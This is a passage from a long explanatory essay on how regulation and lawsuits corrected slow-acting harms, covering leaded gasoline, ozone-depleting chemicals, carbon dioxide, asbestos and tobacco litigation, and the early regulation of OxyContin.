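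General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer profited from lead additives. It now had to meet strict limits on smog, first in California and then under the federal Clean Air Act of 1970, which aimed to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90%. The most promising device was the catalytic converter, which speeds up reactions that turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water, as EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter* explains. Lead coats the catalyst and can ruin it within a few thousand miles. Ethyl still earned about 40% of its revenue from lead additives, and its managers felt betrayed when General Motors announced that it would use converters.

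Car makers and refiners each wanted the other to move first. Refiners did not want to produce a fuel that few cars needed, and car makers could not sell cars that few stations could fill. The two industries also feared that a formal agreement would violate an antitrust settlement, so they waited for the government to decide.

Few drivers chose the cleaner fuel voluntarily. Newsweek Feature Service's *Unleaded petrol in America* reported in October 1970 that unleaded gasoline cost 1 to 3 cents more per gallon and that sales were stagnating. In Chicago, about 30 out of 500 customers bought Amoco's unleaded fuel. This was Olson's collective-action problem, since each driver paid the whole extra cost and got almost none of the cleaner air. President Nixon proposed a tax on lead additives to remove the price difference, but Congress did not pass it. The EPA resolved the problem with a 1973 rule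 requiring stations to offer unleaded fuel, and catalytic converters became standard on most new American cars from the 1975 model year.

### Acting before harm is proved

The converter rule alone would have removed lead from gasoline slowly, as old cars wore out. EPA medical officers wanted a separate limit to protect health, partly because engineers might invent a catalyst that tolerated lead. In November 1973, under a court order to decide within 30 days, the agency required refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon of all gasoline.

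The timing was bad, because oil prices were soaring. The EPA estimated that the cuts would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. An industry advertisement in *The New York Times* put the figure at one million. Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued, and in December 1974 two of three judges on a federal appeals panel threw out the rule.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), all nine judges of the D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the EPA's rule on lead in gasoline by five votes to four. The judges disagreed over the words "will endanger" in the Clean Air Act, which the companies said required the EPA to prove actual harm. Judge Skelly Wright answered for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town even if the town escapes damage. The majority concluded that the law let the agency act on its assessment of a risk, and that lead from exhausts posed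 a significant risk to city children.

The companies also argued that the EPA had to show that lead from gasoline was dangerous on its own. Suppose a child falls ill above 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and food, paint dust and car exhaust each contribute 12. Removing any one source would lower the child's level from 36 to 24. But under the companies' reading, the EPA could not act against any of them, because none reaches 30 alone. The court allowed the EPA to count the sources together. For harms with many causes, this part of the ruling may matter as much as the part about proof.

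One more vote for the companies in 1976 would have left the EPA waiting for proof, and Needleman's study of children's teeth did not appear until 1979. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal. In 1977 Congress changed the standard to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare, and the EPA based its 2009 endangerment finding on greenhouse gases on that wording.

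### The 1985 cost-benefit analysis

In March 1985 the EPA announced that it would cut the limit for leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 that July and to 0.1 in January 1986, a reduction of about 90%. The agency's economists set out the case in Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*. They ran a computer model of the refining industry twice, with the old limit and the new one, and took the difference as the cost. Their main estimates for 1986 were:

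| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and special schooling avoided | 600 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance costs | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Less illness and death from high blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Extra refining costs | 608 |

The economists expected the rule to keep 172,000 children below 25 micrograms per decilitre, the level at which doctors recommended follow-up. They estimated that this would save $900 per child in medical care and $2,600 in extra teaching, which gives the children's figure of about $600 million. They left out lasting damage to intelligence and benefits to children already below 25, so the true benefit was probably much larger.

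Most of the estimated benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, and most of that amount came from 5,160 avoided deaths, valued at $1 million each. The EPA did not rely on the blood pressure estimate because the studies behind it were too new. Without it, the benefits were still about three times the costs.

Maintenance and fuel savings alone came to $1.1 billion, nearly twice the refining cost, so the rule would have paid for itself even if lead had been harmless. Lead and the chemicals added with it corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs. But refiners bore the cost of removing lead, while drivers got the savings, spread over years of repair bills. At the pump, drivers saw only that leaded regular was about 7 cents cheaper. About 16% of cars that needed unleaded fuel were running on leaded, which damaged their catalytic converters.

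Correction had become much cheaper since 1970. The petroleum industry's estimate that year of 2 cents a gallon would have come to about $1.8 billion a year on all the gasoline Americans then bought, or roughly $4.5 billion in 1983 dollars. The 1985 estimate was $608 million, and refiners could meet the limit with their existing equipment. The industry may have exaggerated in 1970, but the earlier rules had also left less lead to remove, because after ten years of new cars with catalytic converters, most gasoline was already unleaded.

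The EPA also let a refinery that used less lead than the limit sell the difference to one that used more, or carry it over for use in the following two years. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) reports that carrying lead over was expected to save more than $200 million. It also reports that the US Army ran 7,600 vehicles on unleaded fuel for three years and found three cases of the valve damage that many people feared older engines would suffer without lead.

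### How the Montreal Protocol worked

DuPont, which had sued to keep lead in gasoline, helped to end the production of chlorofluorocarbons. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee telling him over dinner that the company had not developed a safer gasoline additive because its economists expected gasoline sales to level off, so it would not recoup the $100 million the research would cost. This is one man's memory of a conversation after a good deal of wine, but it fits the company's behaviour.

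DuPont expected to sell the replacements for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and many competitors made them. Substitutes would cost several times as much, so customers would not buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also feared that the United States would act alone and leave the market to European rivals. An international limit removed that risk and created demand for chemicals that DuPont was better placed than most to make. Maxwell and Briscoe therefore treat DuPont's support for the limit as business strategy, though the strategy made sense only because scientists and campaigners had made some regulation likely.

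The treaty required industrial countries to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level in 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level in 1993 and 50% in 1998. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys. A country could therefore cut the uses that were easiest to replace, such as spray cans, and keep using the chemicals in refrigerators for longer.

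Trade limits discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty. Members could not buy the chemicals from non-members and later could not sell to them either. Without these limits, a manufacturer could have moved its factory to a country that had not signed and exported from there.

Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join in 1987. They had done little of the damage and did not want to pay more for refrigerators. In 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund that covers the extra cost of switching, such as converting a refrigerator factory. It has since spent several billion dollars. Both countries joined, and eventually so did every other member of the United Nations.

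Members can also tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a vote that binds all members, without asking each parliament to ratify a new treaty. This let governments act on the regular scientific reviews within months.

Replacing the chemicals proved easier than governments had expected. In 1988 the EPA estimated that cutting American use by half would cost $3.55 per kilogram. Five years later it estimated that ending use entirely would cost $2.45. Electronics firms, which had used the chemicals to clean circuit boards, found they could use water instead or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

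The treaty has not prevented all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery, partly because China cracked down.

The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research suggesting that full recovery could take up to a decade longer, into the 2070s. One reason is leakage of ozone-depleting chemicals that manufacturers use as raw materials, a use the treaty exempts. Another is debris from spacecraft.

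The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) (2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), and covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak. NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, attributed its size to the weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track.

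### Harmful substitutes

Some substitutes cause slow harms of their own. When refiners removed lead from gasoline, some replaced it with methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE), which also prevents knocking. It made cars run cleaner, and by 1990 a trade magazine was calling it the fastest-growing chemical in the world. But MTBE dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly, and thousands of underground gasoline tanks leaked. In 1995 Santa Monica, California, found it in wells that supplied half the city's drinking water. Studies have found that MTBE causes cancer in rats and mice, though nobody has shown this in people.

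In *MTBE* (2004), the law professor Thomas McGarity identified five decisions that could have prevented the problem or greatly reduced it. In 1979, for example, the EPA granted MTBE a waiver for use in gasoline, and in 1988 it required only limited toxicity tests. The agency was concentrating on air and paid too little attention to groundwater. However, the removal of lead accounted for only a small part of MTBE's use. Most MTBE went into gasoline to meet later rules on smog and carbon monoxide, and by 2000 less than 5% was there to replace lead. The oil industry also pointed out that tests had found measurable amounts in only 1.9% of California's public water systems. MTBE caused expensive local damage, and at least 16 states banned it, but the harm was not comparable to what lead did to a whole generation of children.

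The ozone treaty produced a similar problem. Many manufacturers replaced chlorofluorocarbons with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but do trap heat. The HFC that became standard in car air conditioners traps about 1,500 times as much heat over a century as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The chemical it replaced trapped more than 10,000 times as much as carbon dioxide, so the switch also helped the climate. The danger was that HFC use would grow, since billions of people were expected to buy air conditioners.

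In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Richer countries must cut their use by 85% by 2036, and most others by 80% or more in the 2040s. These cuts could avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100. Governments could act quickly because the schedules, the fund and the reviews already existed, and because several chemical companies again had replacements to sell. Some of the newest refrigerants break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which lasts a very long time and is building up in rain and drinking water. Scientists disagree about how much harm it might do.

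### Why the same design was harder to apply to carbon dioxide

The world made about a million tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons a year at the peak. It will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). A few dozen companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, so governments could regulate factories. Carbon dioxide comes from more than a billion vehicles, and from power stations, steelworks, boilers and farms in every country.

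The equipment also lasts much longer than a spray can. A coal plant can run for 40 years or more, and because it is already built, its owner compares the price of new solar power only with the cost of fuel and upkeep. If electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour from a new coal plant but 3 cents from an old one, solar power at 4 cents will stop people building new plants without closing the old ones. Tong and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's existing power plants, vehicles, factories and boilers would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their normal lives. The Global Carbon Project now estimates that 150 billion tonnes can be emitted before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

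Each part of the Montreal design was harder to apply at this scale. A trade ban on products made with fossil fuels would have covered nearly everything. The European Union began charging for the carbon in imported steel, cement and a few other goods only in 2026. In 2024, rich countries promised to raise $300 billion a year in climate finance for poorer ones by 2035. That is far more than the ozone fund has spent in its history, but the recipients called it inadequate. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target and revises it every five years, so members cannot vote to tighten anyone's target. DuPont had a replacement it expected to dominate, but the largest oil companies did not. The main makers of solar panels and batteries are Chinese firms with no oil business to protect.

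These substitutes have nevertheless become cheap. The International Renewable Energy Agency reported in 2025 that electricity from new solar farms cost an average of 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90% less than in 2010, and electricity from new onshore wind farms cost an average of 3.4 cents. It found that 91% of new renewable capacity was cheaper than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. These averages leave out much of the cost of storing electricity and strengthening the grid.

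Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range for 2026 from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Part of the projected decline comes from the conflict in Iran, which reduced oil use. Solar, wind and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, so fossil fuels still supply some of it. Emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes are rising, and the total is expected to reach 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, or 2.3°C to 2.5°C if governments keep their pledges.

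### Does correction come only when it is cheap?

These cases give the claim some support. Governments ended nearly all use of lead and chlorofluorocarbons only after substitutes had become affordable. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, because American regulators did not approve an unleaded fuel for all of their engines until 2022. But the claim does less well when applied to individual decisions:

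| Decision | Was a cheap substitute ready? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US rule requiring unleaded pumps, 1973 | Partly, at 1 to 3 cents more per gallon | Stations sold it |
| US 90% cut in lead, 1985 | Yes | Refiners complied |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | For spray cans, but not for most refrigerators | Countries went beyond the first target |
| German payments for solar power, 2000 | No | Solar installation grew rapidly |
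| Leaded gasoline in Algeria | Yes, for decades | Sales continued until 2021 |

Algeria shows that a country can delay a correction even when it costs little. EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* reports that by 1999 making high-octane gasoline without lead cost refiners only 0.5 to 2 cents more per litre, less than drivers would save on maintenance. Countries still delayed, partly because officials believed that old engines needed lead. Companies selling leaded fuel sometimes encouraged this belief.

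In other cases the rule came first and helped to make the substitute cheap. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price by about 89%. The price falls mainly because manufacturers learn from making the panels people buy, so cheap solar power would have arrived much later if every country had waited for it. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity when it cost many times more than coal power, and German households paid for much of the early learning through their electricity bills.

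Who pays for a correction also matters. Removing lead in 1985 saved the country money but cost refiners $608 million a year, and the ozone treaty raised costs for refrigerator makers but gave DuPont a new market. In both cases an important company had already stopped defending the old product, because General Motors needed unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters and DuPont hoped to sell the replacement. Regulators can sometimes split an industry this way on purpose. Limits on smog gave General Motors a reason to oppose leaded fuel before the EPA had finished its first health rule against lead.

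## Lawsuits over asbestos and tobacco

Injured people can sue a manufacturer without waiting for a regulator to act or for a substitute to become cheap. In the United States, their lawyers usually work for a share of any winnings, often a third, so a victim needs no money to start. This partly solves Olson's collective-action problem, because a lawyer with thousands of clients can afford an investigation that none of them could pay for alone. Lawyers use the term "mass tort litigation" for lawsuits by many people who claim injury from the same product or conduct.

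### What a plaintiff must prove

A plaintiff normally has to show that a company had a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the plaintiff's own injury, and that the claim was filed in time. To collect damages, the plaintiff also needs the company to still exist and have money. All of this is harder when an illness appears long after exposure. For example, a court judges a company by what it should have known when it sold the product, which may have been 40 years earlier.

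Causation in the individual case is often the main obstacle. Epidemiologists can show that smoking causes lung cancer, but a civil court asks whether smoking more likely than not caused this patient's cancer. If smokers die of a disease at R times the rate of non-smokers, the share of their deaths that smoking caused is roughly:

(R − 1) / R

This share passes one half only when R is above 2. The death rates that the Surgeon General's committee reported in 1964 give these results:

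| Disease | R | Deaths caused by smoking, per 100 smokers who died of it | Families who would win on statistics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 10.8 | 91 | All 100 |
| Coronary heart disease | 1.7 | 41 | None |

Under the "more likely than not" test, cigarette companies would pay for nine lung cancer deaths they did not cause and for none of the 41 heart deaths they did cause. A real court also looks at the patient's history, and the formula can understate the harm if smoking makes a disease appear earlier than it otherwise would have. But the test clearly favours companies whose product slightly raises the risk of a common disease. Leaded gasoline harmed children but never led to a wave of lawsuits like those over asbestos and tobacco.

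Mesothelioma is usually easy to attribute to asbestos but hard to attribute to a particular company, since an insulation worker might have breathed fibres from a dozen companies' products. Daughters of women who took diethylstilboestrol had a similar problem, because few could find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In 1980 California's supreme court let them sue the main manufacturers and made each company liable in proportion to its share of the market. Most courts refused to apply this rule to asbestos because some asbestos products were much more dangerous than others.

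Time limits could prevent workers with asbestos disease from suing. Plaintiffs typically had one or two years to sue after an injury, and many state courts at first counted from the worker's first exposure to asbestos, according to a 2005 study of the litigation by RAND, a nonprofit research institute. A worker who fell ill 30 years later was therefore too late to sue. Most states eventually counted from when the worker discovered the injury.

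### Borel v. Fibreboard

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He testified that he blew dust out of his nostrils by the handful at the end of the day, and that he and his coworkers believed the dust dissolved in the lungs. He sued 11 manufacturers in October 1969 but died before the trial, and his widow continued the suit. The jury held the six companies remaining in the case liable and set the total damages at about $79,000.

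In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit rejected an appeal by asbestos manufacturers. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products, so a company could no longer defend itself by saying it had never looked for a danger. The companies had argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968, and also that the danger was obvious to the workers. The court pointed to evidence that doctors had published dozens of articles on asbestos disease before 1935.

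The courts also made causation easier to prove. Nobody could tell which company's dust had made Borel ill, but each exposure added to the damage, so the jury could treat every company as a cause. The companies then had to show how much of the harm each had done. If they could not, each was liable for all of it, a rule called joint and several liability. The Fifth Circuit took this rule from a Texas case in which two companies' pipelines had broken and polluted the same lake.

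### Claims, bankruptcies and trusts

About 730,000 Americans had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 companies and other organisations, according to Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005), in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, a summary of the RAND study. Companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion:

| Where the money went | Billions of dollars | Share |
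|---|---|---|
| Claimants, after their own legal costs | 30 | 42% |
| Defence costs | 21 | 31% |
| Claimants' lawyers and other costs | 19 | 27% |

Claimants received an average of about $41,000 each, but individual payments varied widely. All these figures are estimates, since no national register of claims existed and RAND relied partly on confidential data from both sides.

Most of the growth in claims came from people without cancer, who made up about 80% of new claimants in the 1980s and more than 90% by the late 1990s. Law firms organised mass X-ray screenings near workplaces, filed hundreds of claims together and negotiated them as a group. Defendants often paid for weak claims to settle strong ones.

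Legal deadlines also encouraged workers to sue before they felt ill. The time limit could start when a worker developed a scar on the lining of the lungs, even without symptoms, and in some states a worker who sued over the scar could not sue again over a later cancer. Many courts responded by allowing a second lawsuit for cancer. Others created inactive dockets, where a healthy worker could register a claim and wait. RAND notes that these dockets preserved the right to sue but paid nothing for medical monitoring while workers waited.

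Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 while it was still profitable. It faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more from people who were not yet ill. Under the eventual plan, the company kept operating but gave most of its shares to a trust, which took over all present and future asbestos claims. The trust began paying in 1988 and ran short of cash within about two years. By 2001 it was paying 5% of each claim's agreed value.

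Congress wrote the Manville arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994, requiring the approval of 75% of current claimants who vote. This requirement gave great power to law firms with many clients, and most of those clients did not have cancer. At least 73 companies facing substantial numbers of asbestos claims had gone bankrupt by mid-2004. GAO, Congress's audit office, later counted 60 trusts that had paid about $17.5 billion by 2010. Trusts are cheaper to run than trials and set aside money for people who fall ill later, but they can pay only what the bankrupt company left behind.

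### The American asbestos ban

The EPA began work on an asbestos ban in 1979 and in 1989 issued one that covered almost all asbestos products, in three stages. The agency estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately. The agency had compared a total ban with no further action, but had not calculated what warning labels or stricter workplace controls would achieve. It had also neglected the dangers of substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer. The EPA's own figures implied that banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76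 million per life saved.

The dispute centred on latency. The EPA had counted only the lives the ban would save by 2000 and treated any saved later as an extra, unquantified benefit. The judges objected that a 20-year-old starting work would remain at risk for more than 30 years after the calculation ended. The EPA's omission made the ban look less valuable than it was. But the judges also wanted the agency to discount future lives from the date of injury instead of the date of exposure. At a discount rate of 3%, preventing a death 30 years away counts about 40% as much as preventing one now.

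The EPA did not reissue the ban, and for the next 25 years it never tried to ban another existing chemical under that part of the law. Many people concluded that cost-benefit analysis had made such bans impossible. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild 2023) uses the agency's archives to argue that the ban could have passed a cost-benefit test if the EPA had properly counted the benefits. Rothschild also blames the ban's failure on a fight with the White House budget office over whether the workplace safety agency should handle asbestos instead. She thinks Democrats fixed the wrong problem when Congress amended the law in 2016. They gave up some of the states' power over chemicals in return for removing costs from the decision on whether a risk is unreasonable.

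The next ban came in EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024). It covers chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American industry still imported, and mainly affects eight plants that use it to make chlorine. Converting them will cost about $3 billion, though much of that would have been spent anyway. The EPA could put a dollar value on only some of the health benefits, and it valued preventing the cancers it counted at about $6,000 a year. That figure is small largely because American asbestos use had already fallen below 0.1% of its peak in the early 1970s. According to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, five plants should convert within five years and the other three within five to 12.

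The Trump administration planned to reconsider the EPA's asbestos rule but dropped the plan in July 2025. The EPA said it would consider issuing guidance instead, according to a court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration backs off asbestos rule repeal*. The agency defended the rule at a hearing in June 2026 (Borst, 2026, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*).

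In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the EPA's asbestos ban on 19 November 2026, leaving the ban in force without deciding whether it was lawful. The judges ruled that none of the challengers had properly shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that gives someone the right to sue. The chemical industry's associations had not shown which companies belonged to them. A steelworkers' union, which wanted more protection, described thousands of exposed workers but did not name one. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that firefighters cited data showing twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, but the judges called their claim of increased risk vague conjecture. Victims of a slow harm will often fail this test because nobody can tell which of them it will injure until they fall ill.

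The asbestos ban could still be vulnerable if a better-prepared company challenges it another way. In September the same court struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). The ban also does not address asbestos already in buildings.

### Why smokers lost for 40 years

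Smokers and their families filed about 800 lawsuits between 1954 and 1994, and cigarette companies paid them no damages. In the early cases, companies argued that they could not have foreseen the danger. The legal guide that helped Borel was much more favorable to tobacco companies, because its commentary said that "good tobacco" was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking might be harmful.

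After 1966 the tobacco companies could defend themselves in court by pointing to the warning on every pack, which Congress had required to protect smokers. Borel had not known that asbestos could kill him, but jurors thought smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it.

Cigarette companies made it expensive to sue them. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, sued in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages awarded against a cigarette company, but an appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal law on cigarette warning labels blocked some claims and allowed others, including fraud. By then both Cipollones were dead, and the family dropped the case because their lawyers had spent millions of dollars and could not afford another trial.

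### Documents and state lawsuits

In 1994 someone anonymously sent Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, about 4,000 pages of internal documents from Brown & Williamson. A paralegal named Merrell Williams had copied them while working for the company's lawyers. The documents showed that company officials had privately accepted facts about smoking that they disputed in public, which helped plaintiffs argue that smokers had never made an informed choice.

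In May 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies for what it had spent on treating poor smokers. Because the state was suing over its own spending, the companies could hardly argue that the plaintiff had chosen to take the risk of smoking. The state also did not have to prove what had made any particular patient ill. If smoking causes 91 of every 100 lung cancers among smokers, a state can claim 91% of what it spent treating smokers for lung cancer. Florida passed a law that explicitly allowed this kind of statistical proof. Most other states sued too, and Minnesota forced the companies to hand over about 35 million pages of documents before settling for more than $6 billion in 1998.

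A national deal reached in 1997 needed new legislation, which failed in the Senate. Four states settled separately for about $40 billion, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies. The companies agreed to:

- pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years and continue paying after that
- stop using billboards, cartoon characters and most branded merchandise
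- close the Tobacco Institute and the industry's research council
- put documents from the lawsuits online
- fund a foundation to discourage young people from smoking

In return the states gave up their claims for past and future medical costs. Individual smokers could still sue. State officials later brought similar cases against opioid companies.

### Prices, smoking and the states' money

On the day of the settlement, cigarette companies raised the wholesale price by 45 cents a pack, about a fifth of the retail price. Economists usually estimate that a 10% price increase reduces consumption by about 4%, so a 20% increase should have reduced it by about 8%. American cigarette sales fell by 6% to 10% in 1999, depending on the estimate. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. States also raised cigarette taxes in these years. The foundation's advertisements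 accounted for about a fifth of the decline in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002, according to one study.

The advertising limits probably did less. The companies' spending on advertising and promotion more than doubled between 1998 and 2003, mostly because they paid for discounts that offset some of the price increase.

The agreement did not tell states how to spend the money. GAO found that from 2000 to 2005 they allocated about 30% of it to health care, 23% to closing budget gaps and only 3.5% to reducing smoking. The payments shrink when cigarette sales fall, which gave the states a stake in the companies' survival. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict. More than 30 state attorneys general supported a smaller bond because they feared the company would go bankrupt and stop paying them.

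### The racketeering judgment

The federal government sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written to fight organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction and secondhand smoke.

The government had asked for $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court had already ruled that the law allowed only measures to prevent future violations. Kessler therefore banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. The companies appealed over the wording for years, and the corrections did not appear in newspapers or on television until November 2017.

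### Compensation

Asbestos victims received large sums, but less than half of what companies spent. RAND notes that administrative schemes such as workers' compensation deliver benefits much more cheaply. In the interim version of its study, RAND found that 65% of compensation in the previous decade had gone to people without cancer, according to EHS Today's *Cost of Asbestos Claims Now Tops $54 Billion*. Many of these people had injuries recognized under state law, and some were seriously ill with asbestosis.

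Other claims were probably false. In 2004 researchers asked independent specialists to reread 492 chest X-rays from asbestos lawsuits. The plaintiffs' doctors had found possible asbestos damage in 96% of them, but the specialists found it in less than 5%. A year later a federal judge in Texas, Janis Jack, examined thousands of claims over silica dust, many from people who had already filed asbestos claims, and concluded that the diagnoses had been "manufactured for money".

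The tobacco settlement paid nothing directly to smokers, who largely funded it through higher prices. Arbitrators awarded about $8.2 billion to private lawyers for just three states. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who has testified for the industry, argued that smoking had not cost the states money, because smokers die earlier and need less nursing care. Even if he was right about state budgets, the families of smokers who died had lost far more than the companies paid them.

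### Deterrence

Joint and several liability helps victims but can make a company pay for harm that others caused. If five firms are equally responsible for a $1 million injury and four are bankrupt, the remaining firm may have to pay the whole $1 million. As the main asbestos manufacturers went bankrupt, plaintiffs turned to companies that had used or sold only small amounts. Carroll and colleagues argue that businesses have no reason to behave better if they think their conduct has little effect on what they pay.

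Some plaintiffs' lawyers made this worse by hiding evidence. In 2014 a bankruptcy judge found that lawyers suing Garlock, which made asbestos gaskets, had withheld evidence of their clients' exposure to other companies' products in all 15 cases that he allowed Garlock to investigate fully. He put Garlock's liability at $125 million, while the claimants had asked for more than $1 billion. Garlock had chosen the 15 cases, so they were not a fair sample, but they show that some juries and defendants had based payments on false information.

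The long delay between exposure and illness weakens deterrence even when the right company pays. If a firm earns 7% a year on its money, it can cover a $1 million judgment due in 40 years by setting aside about $67,000 today, and by then the managers who made the decision will probably have retired. Still, American asbestos use fell by more than 90% between 1973 and 1990 without a ban in force. Lawsuits and insurance costs probably contributed, as did workplace limits, publicity and the expectation of a ban, but nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

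### Disclosure

Lawsuits were best at uncovering information. They produced the asbestos companies' letters about keeping the disease quiet, which no regulator had obtained, and the tobacco archive, which now holds more than 14 million documents and has been used in hundreds of studies. Settlements can also hide information. In 1933 Johns-Manville paid 11 workers with asbestosis a total of $30,000, on condition that their lawyer never brought another such case against it. Other lawyers did not learn that they could win until Borel's victory 40 years later.

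### Speed

Smokers began suing in 1954, ten years before the Surgeon General's report, but the tobacco industry did not pay on a large scale until 1998. Courts acted on asbestos long after British inspectors and doctors had recognised the disease, yet *Borel* still came 51 years before the chrysotile ban. Lawsuits can move faster than regulators once people are visibly ill. They are much less useful before that, because a court usually needs an injured plaintiff to award damages for an injury.

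## The opioid epidemic and the failure of its regulators

OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, was subject to controls that had mostly not applied to leaded gasoline or asbestos. It needed FDA approval before sale, under rules that Congress tightened after thalidomide, and only licensed practitioners could prescribe it. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) capped how much of its active ingredient, oxycodone, companies could make each year, and manufacturers and wholesalers had to report their shipments. Officials also counted overdose deaths from death certificates. Even so, opioid overdoses killed about 806,000 Americans between 1999 and 2023, according to the CDC.

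### One sentence on the label

The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995 for moderate to severe pain lasting more than a few days. Each tablet released oxycodone over 12 hours, so it could hold much more of the drug than an ordinary pill. OxyContin's maker, Purdue Pharma (2019), has pointed out that approval rested on 24 studies with more than 700 patients, when two good trials are usually enough. But the studies mostly tested how the body absorbs the drug and whether it relieves pain over short periods. One placebo trial, in 133 people with arthritis, lasted two weeks.

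Purdue gave the FDA no study showing that people were less likely to abuse the tablets. The label nevertheless stated that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue put that sentence at the centre of its marketing to doctors, according to Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017). In its defence, Purdue Pharma (2017) cited a company doctor's testimony that he believed someone at the FDA had added the phrase on their own initiative.

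The FDA explains that it relied partly on experience with MS Contin, a slow-release morphine tablet sold since 1987 without significant reports of abuse. This was a reasonable guess, but anyone could defeat the slow release by crushing the tablet. Art Van Zee, a Virginia doctor who campaigned against the drug, later reported that Purdue had extracted 68% of the oxycodone from a crushed tablet in testing in 1995. GAO's *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003) found that FDA officials had not recognised that people could dissolve the tablets and inject them. The label's warning against crushing may even have taught some people how to do it. The FDA required controlled trials of the drug's effectiveness but allowed a claim about abuse on the label without any trial.

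Curtis Wright, the FDA's medical reviewer for OxyContin, later became a Purdue executive. ProMarket reports that in 2003 he testified that he still believed addiction to OxyContin was rare. Reviewers who may want a job in the industry have a reason to avoid antagonising companies, though Wright's move doesn't prove that he favoured Purdue in 1995.

Even a more careful reviewer would have faced a gap in the approval process. The National Academies found that the FDA generally reviewed opioids like other drugs, weighing the benefits and risks for a patient who takes them as directed. That approach leaves out the risks to a patient's teenage son who finds the bottle and to anyone who buys the tablets on the street.

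### The 1980 letter

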